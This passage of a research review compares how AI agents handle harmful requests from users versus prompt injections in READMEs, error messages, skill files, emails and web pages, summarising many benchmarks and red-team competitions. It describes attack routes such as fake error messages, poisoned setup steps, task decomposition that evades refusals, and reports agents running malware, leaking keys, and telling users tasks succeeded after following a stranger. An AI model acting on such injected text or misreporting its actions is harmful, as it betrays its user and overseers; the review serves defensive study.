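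Attacks succeeded on 73.0% of the 300 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 48.0% with Claude Opus 4.5. A task counts as attempted unless the agent refuses it in all three runs, so subtracting a Claude system's attempt rate from 100% gives the share of tasks it refused every time. None of the six open-weight agents refused any task in all three runs. The last column is for CoAct-1, in which GPT-5 plans the work and assigns subtasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which operates the screen.

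| Type of harm (number of tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CoAct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malware (32) | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| Damaging the system (14) | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Harmful code in a software project (13) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaking data (25) | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Fake login pages (64) | 16 | 27 | 0 |

These results come closest to refusal rates by operation on a desktop, but the users weren't asking for harm, and a count of three refusals in a row is stricter than a refusal rate per run. To refuse, the agent had to notice something suspicious in what it was reading. Both Claude models often noticed it when programs were attached to emails, and Opus sometimes opened such a file first and found the malicious code. But when a software project's README contained an instruction to run a setup script, both models ran the script without looking inside it. The README had a similar effect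 on GPT-5.4 in the coding experiment.

Ding and colleagues then rewrote the 250 instructions without pop-ups so that the user openly asked for the harmful result, and kept the environment the same. The table shows the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded at least once in three tries.

| System | Harmless-sounding instruction (%) | Openly malicious instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.8 | 9.2 |
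| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8 | 5.6 |
| CoAct-1 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 93.2 | 39.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B with MirrorGuard | 46.0 | 34.8 |

The first three names are certain, because the separate results for each type of harm add up to exactly these percentages over the 250 tasks. The fourth is an inference. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a small open-weight agent, and MirrorGuard is a safety program that checks an agent's reasoning at each step and rewrites it when it detects harmful intent. The researchers also ran MirrorGuard on another agent, EvoCUA-8B, but attacks on EvoCUA-8B succeeded in only 48 of 300 tasks, too few to be 46% of 250.

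For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rewriting cut the number of successful tasks from 172 to 23. Lack of skill can't explain much of the drop, since the model had produced the same harmful results when the request sounded harmless. The drop fits Tian and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped refusing once they removed the malicious purpose from the request. MirrorGuard's drop of only 11 points suggests that a program that watches each step depends less on the user's wording than Claude's training does.

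The request comes from the user in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent responds to a request injected through a web page. The experiment also changes two things at once, because an openly malicious instruction reveals that the user means harm and often that the result is harmful, a fact the agent would otherwise have to discover for itself. An attacker who writes on a web page can leave out both facts and so get past refusals that depend on them.

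A smaller experiment in the same paper kept the user's goal and changed only how the model received it. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused at the first step in all three runs but that CoAct-1 had never refused. They replaced the user's original instruction with the list of subtasks that GPT-5 had written for Claude. The attack success rate was 79.1% with the subtasks and 27.9% with the original instruction. When Claude first reconstructed the user's goal from the subtasks and then received that reconstruction as its instruction, the rate was 86.1%. Because the researchers had chosen tasks on which the two systems differed greatly, the gap would shrink somewhat in a random sample. This selection can distort the results substantially, since Claude's rate on the same original instruction rose from 0 in the earlier runs to 27.9% in this experiment.

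GPT-5 also refused more often when it had to delegate larger subtasks. In a test of 80 tasks, it refused 5 when it could delegate only two steps at a time and 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once, because writing out the whole plan made the danger easier to see. In some of these runs, GPT-5 neither refused nor complied. With the IT department's email, for example, it told Claude to paste the recommended command into the terminal without running it.

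### The same text in a file, a log and an error message

In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the user's request the same and changed where the injected text appeared. They studied coding agents on projects shared by several teams. An attacker controls one team's service, such as the back end of a web application, which returns errors to a second team's agent. The service may report its own errors, but it has no authority to tell the agent to change files on the second team's computers.

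The researchers kept the agent's task, the state of the project, the attacker's goal and the injected text identical to the byte, and varied where the text appeared. It was in a debugging file already in the project, a log from the running software, or the error message that the service returned when the agent used it. The researchers made sure the model received the text in all three conditions, so differences in exposure can't explain the results. They used three security-sensitive operations and the same simple agent software throughout.

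| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging file | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Log from the running software | 35.6 | 57.8 |
| Error message in response to the agent's own action | 93.3 | 97.8 |

All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 45, which probably means 15 runs of each operation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the counts are 1 of 45 for the file and 44 of 45 for the error message. Testing injection in only one of these places would have made the model look either almost immune or almost defenceless.

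An agent that fixes software has to act on error messages, because it uses them to decide what to do next. It can ignore a strange note in a file and still finish the job, but an error blocks its work. Fu and colleagues also found high attack success rates in two released products, 61.3% for OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% for Anthropic's Claude Code, although the products resisted several attacks until the researchers reworded them.

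There was no condition in which the user asked for the three operations, so the results can't show that an agent is more likely to carry them out when the request comes from an error message than when it comes from the user. The attacks in the wider study include loops that use up computing resources and changes to a developer's working files. Developers legitimately ask for some of these file changes. If Claude would have carried out all three operations for its user, the 97.8% shows that it didn't check who had authorised the change, not that a refusal failed.

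An earlier study reached a similar result with false error messages. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested systems in which one model coordinates several agents, such as one that opens files and one that runs code. The user asked the system to open a file or web page that contained a fake error message, according to which the system had to run the file to read it. When the attack worked, the coordinator passed the file to the agent that runs code. With web pages, the attack worked in 45% to 64% of cases, averaged across models. Other researchers' published injection attacks, which give the agent a direct command, almost never got the same systems to run malicious code.

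Triedman and colleagues also saw harmful runs in which one of the agents had refused. In one, the coding agent declined to produce a malicious program. The file-opening agent then wrote its own, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and the system ran it at once. In another, the coordinator judged that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it instead. It made an empty substitute file, noticed that this wasn't what the user wanted, and ran the original. A count of refusals would have included both runs, although each ended with the attacker in control of the machine. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the examples come from individual logs, so they don't show how often this happens.

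### A message from an acquaintance and an instruction in a record

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, September 2026) compares two kinds of text that an agent comes across while working for its user. The experiment added obstacles to 618 tasks in nine simulated apps, which agents use through function calls instead of a screen. In one example, a user wants to change the password of her payment account to one she has chosen, but one of her contacts has sent an email asking for a different one. Lia and Roy Dipta call this an authority cue, because the sender has no authority over the user's task. The other kind is an ordinary injection, which asks whoever reads it to do something unrelated to the task, such as replying with the new password.

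The experiment tested sixteen models. When all the obstacles were present, agents followed the acquaintance's message in 37.1% of runs and the injected instruction in 10.2%, so they followed the message more than three times as often. Some of this difference arose because the message reached the agent in 77.4% of runs and the injected text in only 56.0%. Among runs in which the text reached the agent, the rates were 46.2% and 19.5%, so agents followed the message less than two and a half times as often.

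The newest models showed the difference most clearly. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of tasks without an obstacle, 93.7% with an injection and 45.6% with an acquaintance's message. GPT-6 Astra completed 90.8%, 90.7% and 66.7% under the same conditions. Both models ran each task only once, but the drops with an acquaintance's message are too large for that to matter much.

The user wrote neither text, so both count as injected requests, and Lia and Roy Dipta didn't compare either with a direct request. But they found that a message from an acquaintance often overrode the user's own instruction, which doesn't fit well with the idea that agents simply rank the prompt above everything else. In about half of the runs in which the agent read the acquaintance's message, it did what the message asked and told the user that the task had succeeded. Few agents stopped and said they couldn't finish.

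The two texts differ in more than their sender. The acquaintance asks the agent to change a detail of the job it is already doing, while the injection is a request for an extra job. An agent that pays the wrong person has still made one payment, as instructed, and may never notice that it had two competing instructions. The injection's effect also depended on where it appeared. It made models fail 3.6% of the tasks they would otherwise have completed when it came in an email, and 24.3% when it came in a text message. The acquaintance's message made them fail about 46% in either place. So the size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers built the injection, as they acknowledge.

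### Does the type of operation explain the difference?

The difference between unauthorised and overtly harmful operations could explain why these results differ. If an operation is harmful only because it lacks permission, agents should comply far more often when the user requests it directly than when the request is injected. If the operation is overtly harmful, a direct request has no advantage, and a web page that hides the purpose of the request could even succeed more often than a user who is honest about it.

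The coding experiment is the best place to check this explanation because it tests several operations through both the prompt and the README. Listing a project's files is an ordinary request from a developer, while deleting the account file and making the administrator command erase the disk are harmful whoever asks. If the explanation is right, the gap between prompt and README should be wide for listing files and narrow or reversed for the other two operations.

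| Operation | Prompt (%) | README (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the project's files | 100 | 86 | 14 |
| Delete the account file | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Make the administrator command erase the disk | 67 | 0 | 67 |

The gap was the opposite of the predicted one. GPT-5.4 followed the README almost as it followed its user for the harmless operation, but ignored or refused the README for the dangerous ones. The prediction assumed that the agent would refuse its user, and GPT-5.4 mostly didn't. If it had refused to delete the account file in every run, both figures would be 0, so the README's figure still wouldn't be higher.

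Other results fit the explanation better. Sehwag and colleagues' attack goals, many of which were everyday actions such as sending an email, succeeded with Claude Opus 4.7 far more often from the prompt than from tool output. In Lupinacci and colleagues' malware test, the two routes had similar results because most models that complied by one route also complied by the other, with 17 models complying by one and 15 by the other. Similar results would be a much better sign if the models had refused by both routes.

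The type of operation can't explain why results differed when the operation stayed the same. Fu and colleagues used the same three operations in the file, the log and the error message, but the success rate still went from 2.2% to 97.8%. Both texts in Lia and Roy Dipta's study asked for things the user hadn't authorised. Agents also followed the acquaintance about as often when the message concerned money or passwords as when it concerned something easy to undo.

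The distinction itself also has a problem, because how harmful an operation looks to the agent depends partly on the wording of the request, which an attacker controls when the request is injected. Ding and colleagues made an operation look overtly harmful by changing the instruction, while the result on the computer stayed the same.

A better predictor across these studies is whether the request looks like part of the job the user has already given the agent. The README does, because the user told the agent to read the documentation. An error message is a reply to the agent's own action, and the acquaintance's email is about the very password the agent is changing. A command in a data file and an unrelated favour in somebody's notes have no such connection. This explanation was formed after seeing the results. Fu and colleagues come closest to testing it, because they moved identical text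 closer to the agent's work and the success rate rose. The explanation doesn't account for why GPT-5.4 followed the tool description so readily, unless the model treats anything in that position as an instruction from the developer.

Most of the contradiction arises because some experiments tested only one route. In the experiments that tested both, agents complied more with the user's prompt than with a file or document. Injected text was most successful in the experiments that used error messages, but in those no user asked for the same thing. Only one agent is known to have refused an overtly harmful operation from its user and then carried out the same operation for another source. This was a model in Lupinacci and colleagues' test that refused to run malware from the user's prompt but ran it for another agent.

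Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be a good candidate for the missing experiment. Openly malicious requests from its user succeeded in only 9.2% of Ding and colleagues' tasks, even with three tries at each, while Fu and colleagues' error messages succeeded in 97.8% of runs. These figures can't be compared directly because they come from different operations on different software. Fu and colleagues' experiment could be rerun with one added condition, in which the user requests the three operations that the model carried out for the error message, to show whether the model would refuse them.

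## Studies that measure both routes with different tasks or attacks

Several larger studies have tested agents on direct and injected requests without using the same harmful operation for both. In one group of tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In the other, the agent encounters an attacker's text while doing harmless work. The studies report a rate for each group, but the difference between the rates can come from the tasks, attackers, wording or scoring as well as from the route.

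A hypothetical agent might carry out 10% of requests for overtly harmful operations and 60% of requests for ordinary-looking ones, whether they come from the user or are injected. If a benchmark's direct tasks are all overtly harmful and its injected tasks all look ordinary, it will find that the agent complies with injected requests six times as often, even though the route has no effect on this agent.

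### A public competition with 1.8 million attempts

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a competition in which members of the public tried to make AI agents break their rules. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models and succeeding more than 62,000 times. According to Gray Swan (2025), the models stayed anonymous during the challenge, so participants couldn't seek out a weak one by name.

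The agents worked in 44 scenarios, for example as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. They called functions instead of operating a screen, and the organisers simulated the tools. Automated judges decided whether an attack had succeeded, and participants could appeal to a human.

The table gives the percentage of user sessions in which the attack succeeded. One session could include several attempts. If each success ended one session, there were about half a million sessions, too many for chance to explain the large differences.

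| Type of violation | Direct attacks (%) | Injected attacks (%) | Both (%) | Injected rate divided by direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Pursuing a goal that conflicts with the agent's rules | 7.0 | – | 7.0 | – |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 | 15.9 | 8.8 |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 | 12.7 | 4.8 |

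Injected attacks succeeded more often than direct attacks in every category that has figures for both. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, the category closest to what a computer-use agent does, where injected attacks succeeded nearly nine times as often. One category has no figure for injected attacks, but this hardly affects the total. Direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% to 7.8% of sessions in the other three categories, so excluding that category would keep the direct total in the same range.

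The two columns probably cover different tasks, though. Zou and colleagues write that they encouraged participants to try both routes in all scenarios. But each of the five example scenarios in their appendix is labeled direct or indirect, and the two indirect ones have a fixed slot for the attacker's text in a tool's result. If the other 39 scenarios are set up the same way, the scenario mostly determined the route. If participants did choose the route, they had reason to prefer whichever one was working, since some prizes rewarded the number of successes and speed.

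The examples also differ in what the agent had been told. In the three direct ones, the participant tries to get another patient's records, sell insulin at ten times the legal price, or send spam for a fraudulent cryptocurrency, all of which the developer's instructions expressly forbid. In one of the indirect examples, the attacker tries to get a calendar assistant to delete all the user's events for 2025. The assistant's instructions let it delete events when the user asks and don't forbid clearing the calendar. The agents in the direct examples could refuse by following a written rule, but the calendar assistant had to notice that the request hadn't come from its user. That difference alone could produce a large gap between the two routes.

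The other indirect example had a stricter rule than any of the direct ones. A hiring assistant was told to give the lowest score to any résumé containing instructions to award a high one, and the participant had to get a high score anyway. Zou and colleagues don't report success rates for individual scenarios, so it's unclear how much such rules helped.

The direct attacks also relied on deception, often by imitating the developer's instructions or the model's own reasoning, or by pretending that a new session had begun. Participants could continue over several messages and got immediate feedback. Plain requests would presumably have succeeded less often than the 5.7% measured for these attacks. Some successes were also dubious. For example, one participant convinced the insulin agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated, which would have justified the price, and the automated judges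 counted this as a success.

In the calendar example, the session starts with the user's request and the agent's search already in place, and the agent reads the injected text next. Because the agent always sees the injection, the test makes injection look more dangerous than it would be to a user whose agent might not open that page.

The competition also recorded only successes, so its figures don't distinguish refusing a request from ignoring it, and its results by route are averaged over all the models. The results therefore don't identify any model that refused its user and then obeyed a web page. A later competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on indirect injection.

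### Desktop benchmarks

*OS-Harm* has 150 tasks on a simulated desktop, divided among deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and the agent's own misbehaviour. All the models tested, including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied with many of the misuse requests and were "relatively vulnerable" to injection. They took unsafe actions of their own accord only occasionally. These results don't establish which of the first two routes was worse. The injections were static, meaning they weren't adapted to the model under attack, and an attacker who adapted them would probably succeed more often.

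A language model judged the runs, and its safety judgments had an F1 score of 0.79 against those of human reviewers. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one number, where 1 means perfect agreement. A difference of a few points between the routes could therefore come from the judge's errors.

*RiOSWorld*, a larger benchmark by Yang, Shao and colleagues, gives a figure for each source of risk. It tested ten models on 492 desktop tasks. In 238 of them the risk comes from the user's request, and in 254 it comes from the environment, such as a phishing site or a pop-up. GPT-4o judged from each agent's reasoning and actions whether the agent had intended the risky behaviour at any step, and the share that had is close to an attempt rate. A script then checked whether the risky outcome had occurred.

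Agents showed the intention in 89.1% of tasks with environmental risks and 81.3% of tasks with risky user requests. They completed the outcome in 60.3% and 59.1% of these tasks, respectively.

These two groups don't correspond to direct and injected requests, however. The user group includes 23 tasks in which the user points the agent to a file that an attacker may have altered, so the harmful instruction is often injected. The environmental group includes fake websites and tests meant to keep bots out, and many of its tasks contain no injected command, as in Ding and colleagues' OS-Blind. Agents often clicked on a pop-up because they aimed for its close button and missed.

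Moving the 23 file tasks to the environmental group reverses the order. Agents then showed the intention in 88.7% of the remaining user tasks and 86.0% of the enlarged environmental group. For completed outcomes, the figures are 60.0% and 57.7%. These percentages weight each category's average by its number of tasks. Because the direction of the difference depends on how 23 of the 492 tasks are classified, the result doesn't show that either route is worse.

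Three of the categories come closer to comparing user requests with injected ones. In one, the user asks for a potentially damaging operation on the operating system. In another, the instruction is in the altered file. In the third, on-screen text, such as an urgent notice or a request for cooperation, is meant to get the agent to do something risky. The table shows how often agents intended the risky behaviour.

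| Model | Operation requested by the user, 30 tasks (%) | Instruction in an altered file, 23 tasks (%) | Misleading text on the screen, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 69.6 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7 | 65.2 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7 | 30.4 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7 | 30.4 | 88.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.3 | 34.8 | 94.0 |
| Average of all ten models | 91.3 | 41.1 | 89.8 |

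Agents followed instructions on the screen about as often as they followed their user's, but they followed instructions in a file less than half as often. This fits the matched experiments, in which coding agents largely ignored instructions in files but acted on error messages. Some of the low rates for files may be due to agents not seeing the instructions. Llama 3.2 90B attempted 90% of the damaging operations its user requested but only one of the 23 file tasks, possibly because the limit of 15 steps per task stopped it before it reached the instruction in the file.

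The way Yang and colleagues built the benchmark also makes the two groups look more alike. They ran candidate tasks several times, mostly kept those that often triggered the risk, and made the risk easier to trigger in some tasks. They filtered both groups this way, so the high rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Agents also attempted about nine in ten damaging operations when their user asked (first column), which leaves very little refusal that could transfer to injected requests.

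### An early phone benchmark

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) found a much clearer gap in agents that operate an Android phone. It has 100 risky everyday tasks, 100 similar but harmless ones and 50 tasks with an injected request. In one injection task, the user asks the agent to check a text message, which tells it to sell the user's shares. The models with published injection results are all old now.

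The agents could refuse the task or ask for the user's consent, and Lee and colleagues counted both as refusals. The first column below uses the original set of risky everyday tasks, before the researchers expanded it.

| Model | Risky everyday tasks refused (%) | Injected requests resisted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 6 (3 of 50) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82 | 16 (8 of 50) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 30 (15 of 50) |

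All three models did 30 to 66 points worse against injection. When the injected text misled the agents, they typically treated it as new instructions and tried to carry them out. Gemini refused most of the risky requests from its user but resisted few injected ones, as one would expect if refusals don't carry over.

The agents' prompt may have helped to create the gap. It required them to write down any safety concerns before acting and listed things to watch for, including illegal acts, offensive content and the sharing of private information, but the list did not include instructions in messages from other people. With a basic prompt without the safety guidance, GPT-4o refused only 6% of the risky everyday tasks. Most of its refusals therefore depended on guidance that was better suited to harmful requests from the user than to injected ones.

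The researchers also doubled the everyday tasks by adding a version of each with a hint about how to complete it. They expanded 10 injection scenarios into 50 tasks by translating the injected text or applying known jailbreaking methods, so Claude's 15 successful defences could come from as few as three scenarios.

The types of operation also differed. The everyday tasks include plainly unethical ones and ones in which the user means no harm, such as sharing a photo that turns out to show credit card details. Selling shares is harmful only without the user's permission, so an agent's tendency to refuse unethical requests was unlikely to prevent it.

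### Robot arms and agents that never refused

The most recent comparison, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), tested coding agents that control a robot arm. Sun and Zhang, who also worked on the phone study that included GPT-5.4, ran three newer OpenAI models in the company's Codex software on 36 simulated tasks. In 17 tasks, an innocent request is dangerous because of something in the scene, such as wiping a computer part with a wet cloth. In 8, the user asks for something harmful, such as drawing a hateful symbol. In the other 11, the agent reads injected instructions in an email, a software update notice or the output of the robot's driver.

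Reviewers watched videos of the runs and sorted the runs into successful attacks, refusals and failed attempts. They counted an agent as refusing if it explained the risk and waited for the user's confirmation. No model refused anything on any route. The table's counts of successful attacks are calculated from the published percentages, which also imply that three of the five settings have results for only seven of the eight misuse tasks.

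| Model and reasoning setting | Harmful request from the user | Injected request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6 of 7 | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 5 of 7 | 9 of 11 |

Injection succeeded more often than the user's own request in three settings and less often in the other two. Sun and Zhang emphasise that injection worked consistently, in 82% to 91% of tasks, but that range is a difference of one task (nine versus ten).

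Differences in the skill required probably explain much of the gap. To draw a symbol, the agent has to plan a series of strokes and move the arm accurately. Some injected requests only asked it to change a number in a settings file, and Sun and Zhang counted those attacks as successful once the agent saved the change, even if the arm never moved. With more reasoning, Astra's misuse rate rose from half the tasks to all of them while its injection rate barely changed, as one would expect if the drawing tasks were harder to finish.

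These agents never refused their user, so the experiment can't show whether refusals carry over to injected requests. It also can't show that the agents attempted every injected request, because the reviewers had no label for an agent that ignored the injected text and continued its work. The reviewers would presumably have recorded such a run as a failed attempt.

Eight tasks are also too few to show that a model never refuses. A model that refused 30% of such requests would refuse none of eight about 6% of the time. Some of the requests were mild, such as one for a swear word on a whiteboard, which a model might reasonably write. Still, GPT-5.4 refused 38 of 50 harmful requests as a phone agent, so the absence of refusals here is surprising. The robot, the Codex software, the choice of tasks and the newer models could each have contributed.

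Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks without injection on a real robot arm, once each, with GPT-6 Astra. Three were harmful requests from the user and two were innocent requests in a dangerous scene, and the harmful outcome occurred in all five.

### When injection comes out worse

Injection succeeded more often than direct requests in every category of the 2025 competition that had figures for both routes, and for all three models in the phone benchmark. Neither route was consistently more successful in the desktop and robot results. In RiOSWorld, the more successful route depends on how one classifies 23 tasks, and in the robot study it changes with the model and its reasoning setting.

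Injection succeeded more often than direct requests where agents often resisted their user. Direct attacks failed in 94% of the competition's sessions, and the phone agents refused between 36% and 82% of their user's risky requests, so injection could succeed much more often. In RiOSWorld, agents intended the risky behaviour in 81% of the tasks with risky user requests, so the rate for injection could have been at most 19 points higher. In the coding experiment, where GPT-5.4 mostly did what its user asked, injection through files succeeded less often than direct requests.

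This pattern has two possible explanations. Agents may have learned to refuse harmful requests mainly when they come from the user. Or the direct tasks in the competition and the phone benchmark may have been easier to recognise as forbidden. Many of them broke a written rule or were plainly unethical, while some of the injected tasks asked for ordinary operations such as deleting appointments or selling shares. Neither study can separate these explanations, because neither tested the same operation by both routes.

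The phone benchmark suggests that a model's refusals of its user are a poor guide to how it will handle injection. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more of its user's risky requests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but resisted about half as many injected ones. The benchmark has only ten underlying scenarios, so this reversal could be due to which ones the researchers chose.

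## Injection tests of newer agents

Many of the agents in the comparisons so far ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since trained their models harder against injected instructions, and this seems to have worked in some tests. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) cites Anthropic's browser tests from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the safety report published with the model. When the attacker had several tries at each scenario, injection succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6.

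These figures cover only web browsing, and they don't show whether Sonnet 4.6 refused or ignored the injected requests it didn't carry out. Tests by other researchers suggest that newer agents resist injection well in some settings and badly in others, and that they mostly resist by ignoring the injected text.

### Web pages and skill files

Saban tested whether attacks that had succeeded against older browser agents still worked. Most of the original attack texts are unpublished, so he wrote versions by hand from the descriptions in the papers. He put them on eight imitation websites, including a staff portal, a shop and an email service, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ordinary tasks such as filing a request for leave. A program then checked whether the agent had followed the injected instructions, for example by typing a planted code or opening a planted address. Neither model did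 so in any of 140 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the attacks' true success rate.

The 140 runs are less varied than one might expect from their number. The ten attacks that most closely followed earlier papers ran on only two tasks, a leave request and an email reply, and GPT-5.4 never finished the email reply. Saban's run counts also imply that four of the 140 runs were controls with no injection.

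Saban left out one task, in which the agent has to read a bank balance, because his answer key contained an outdated balance. That error doesn't affect whether the agent obeyed the injection, a banner claiming that the task was already complete. Each model stopped once without giving the balance. Including the task gives 2 successful injections in 158 runs and an upper bound of 4.5%. Stopping early is a minor harm, so this doesn't change the overall result much.

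Saban also varied the system prompt. One version told the agent to follow any instructions or notices on the page, and another told it that all page content was untrusted. Sonnet 4.6 finished its job in all 24 runs and never followed the injected text, so Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training and not from its prompt. He is probably right, but the 24 runs covered four prompts, so the one that encouraged compliance probably had only six. If the agent never followed the injected text in six runs, the true rate could still be as high as 46%. He didn't try the prompt that encouraged compliance on GPT-5.4.

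An automated attack did no better than the handwritten ones. It added random strings of word fragments to Saban's texts, with up to five tries for each pairing of task and text, and failed in all 100 runs. The method improves on whichever string has done best so far, but no string worked, so it was guessing at random. The test cost about $10, and Saban doesn't claim that stronger automated attackers would fail.

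The models did slightly worse against attacks that Saban hadn't written. He ran them 50 times on VPI-Bench, a public benchmark that puts the injected text in the screenshots the agent sees. The agents began pursuing the attacker's goal in 1 of 30 runs with a pop-up and in 5 of 20 runs with a malicious email or chat message. In most of those six runs, the agent opened an outside website, where a login page stopped it.

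The same two models were far more vulnerable as coding agents. Coding agents can load skill files, which contain instructions for a certain kind of job. Developers get these files from colleagues or online marketplaces. Saban wrote skill files that contained a harmful step, such as uploading the project's secret keys. The user then asked for something routine, such as saving and publishing recent changes to the code. A language model judged whether the agent had carried out the harmful step, and its judgments matched Saban's labels in at least 90% of the runs he checked.

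| Model | Followed the injection in the browser | Most successful skill file | All skill files tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 82 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 58 | 79 of 100 (79%) | 227 of 340 (67%) |

All of Sonnet 4.6's failures came from one of the three skill files, a long checklist of routine steps that included the harmful one. The model resisted the other two files in all 80 runs, including the file that worked best on GPT-5.4. A test with only those two files would have made Sonnet 4.6 look as safe in coding as in the browser.

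Saban's explanation is that developers have trained their models against browser attacks, which researchers test heavily, and that this training hasn't spread to skill files. His two tests also differ in their jobs, harmful goals and scoring, although he writes that only the place of the injection differs. His skill-file attacks are numbered up to 54, which suggests he refined them much more than the browser ones.

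The two kinds of text also play different roles. An agent can ignore a notice on a leave form and still file the request, but the user loads a skill file so that the agent will follow it. Saban answers, correctly, that in both cases the user is innocent and a stranger wrote the harmful text. The danger to the user is also the same. But it is harder for an agent to spot one bad step in instructions it should mostly follow than to ignore a notice unrelated to its task.

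### Setup instructions written by a stranger

The desktop tests by Liao and colleagues have the same difficulty. When agents had to navigate to the injected text themselves, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 38 of 46 cases (83%) and Opus 4.6 did so in 25 of 50 (50%). Both rates are far above Saban's results for browsers, even though Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 belong to the same generation.

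Part of the reason is that Liao and colleagues used only the 50 cases that had worked best against older agents, out of 864 in the full benchmark. Opus 4.6 resisted half of these, and attacks from the full benchmark would probably succeed against it well under 50% of the time.

The other part is what the user asks for. In each case, the user wants help installing software, changing a setting or setting up a project, and tells the agent to find the instructions in a forum post, a shared document or a chat. The attacker adds a harmful step and claims that the setup requires it. In the chat cases, the user tells the agent to ask a particular IT specialist what to do, and his reply includes the harmful step. An agent that ignored every instruction from anyone but its user couldn't do these tasks.

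Liao and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the user's request. In one version, the user asked for the setup in general terms, and in another they described it in more detail. In a third, the user asked only for the instructions and said that the agent didn't need to run them. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in at least one of three runs.

| Agent | General request (%) | Detailed request (%) | Report the instructions only (%) |
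|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 65.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 47.5 | 38.5 | 0 |
| Operator, every check approved | 41.4 | 21.1 | 1.4 |

When the user asked only for a report, the attacks almost stopped working on Claude and Operator, but GPT-4o still carried out the harmful step in more than a third of cases. These models are old, but Claude and Operator obeyed the stranger mostly when the user had told them to act on what the stranger wrote, which helps explain the difference between Saban's browser tests and his skill-file tests.

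### What training against injection changes

The effect of training against injection is easier to isolate with Meta SecAlign than by comparing a model with its successor, because developers change many other things between releases. Meta SecAlign is Meta's open-weight Llama model with additional training to ignore instructions in the material it processes. *INFUSE*, which tests agents that work in a terminal, compares it with the original Llama on the same 400 combinations of task and attack. The additional training cut the attack success rate from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger model and from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller one.

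Liao and colleagues ran the larger SecAlign model on their 50 setup cases, where the harmful step appears in setup instructions. The model resisted more than nine in ten attacks in the terminal, but in the setup cases it started on the harmful step 52% of the time and completed it 32% of the time. The researchers didn't test the original Llama on these cases, so the training may have helped here too.

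A warning in the prompt can also help. When Liao and colleagues told Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator that web pages might contain malicious instructions, attack success on the 50 cases fell by nearly half, to around 50%. A similar warning in *INFUSE*, repeated after everything the agent read, cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. Saban couldn't measure such an effect, because Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even without a warning.

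### Attackers who keep trying

Saban's attackers had a fixed text or a few random guesses. In a competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes in the UK and the US, people could revise their attacks as often as they liked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

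Eight of the 41 scenarios used computer-use agents, which did tasks such as booking or moderating content on simple websites. In these scenarios, 3.13% of attack attempts succeeded overall, and the rate was 1.1% against Opus 4.5 and 16.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the models weren't tested in these scenarios because they couldn't process images.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.1% of the time in the competition and 83% of the time in the desktop test. Most of the difference comes from how the two tests work. Liao and colleagues used attacks that had already succeeded against other agents, while the competition counted every failed draft. The competition's computer-use injections also appeared in places such as sidebars and advertisements, which an agent can usually ignore without harming its work.

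For most attacks in the competition to count as successes, the agent had to take the harmful action and then write a final message that gave the user no sign of it. Only 23.7% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions also passed the check on its message, so it took harmful actions in about 2% of attempts, roughly four times the headline figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro took harmful actions in about 16% of attempts.
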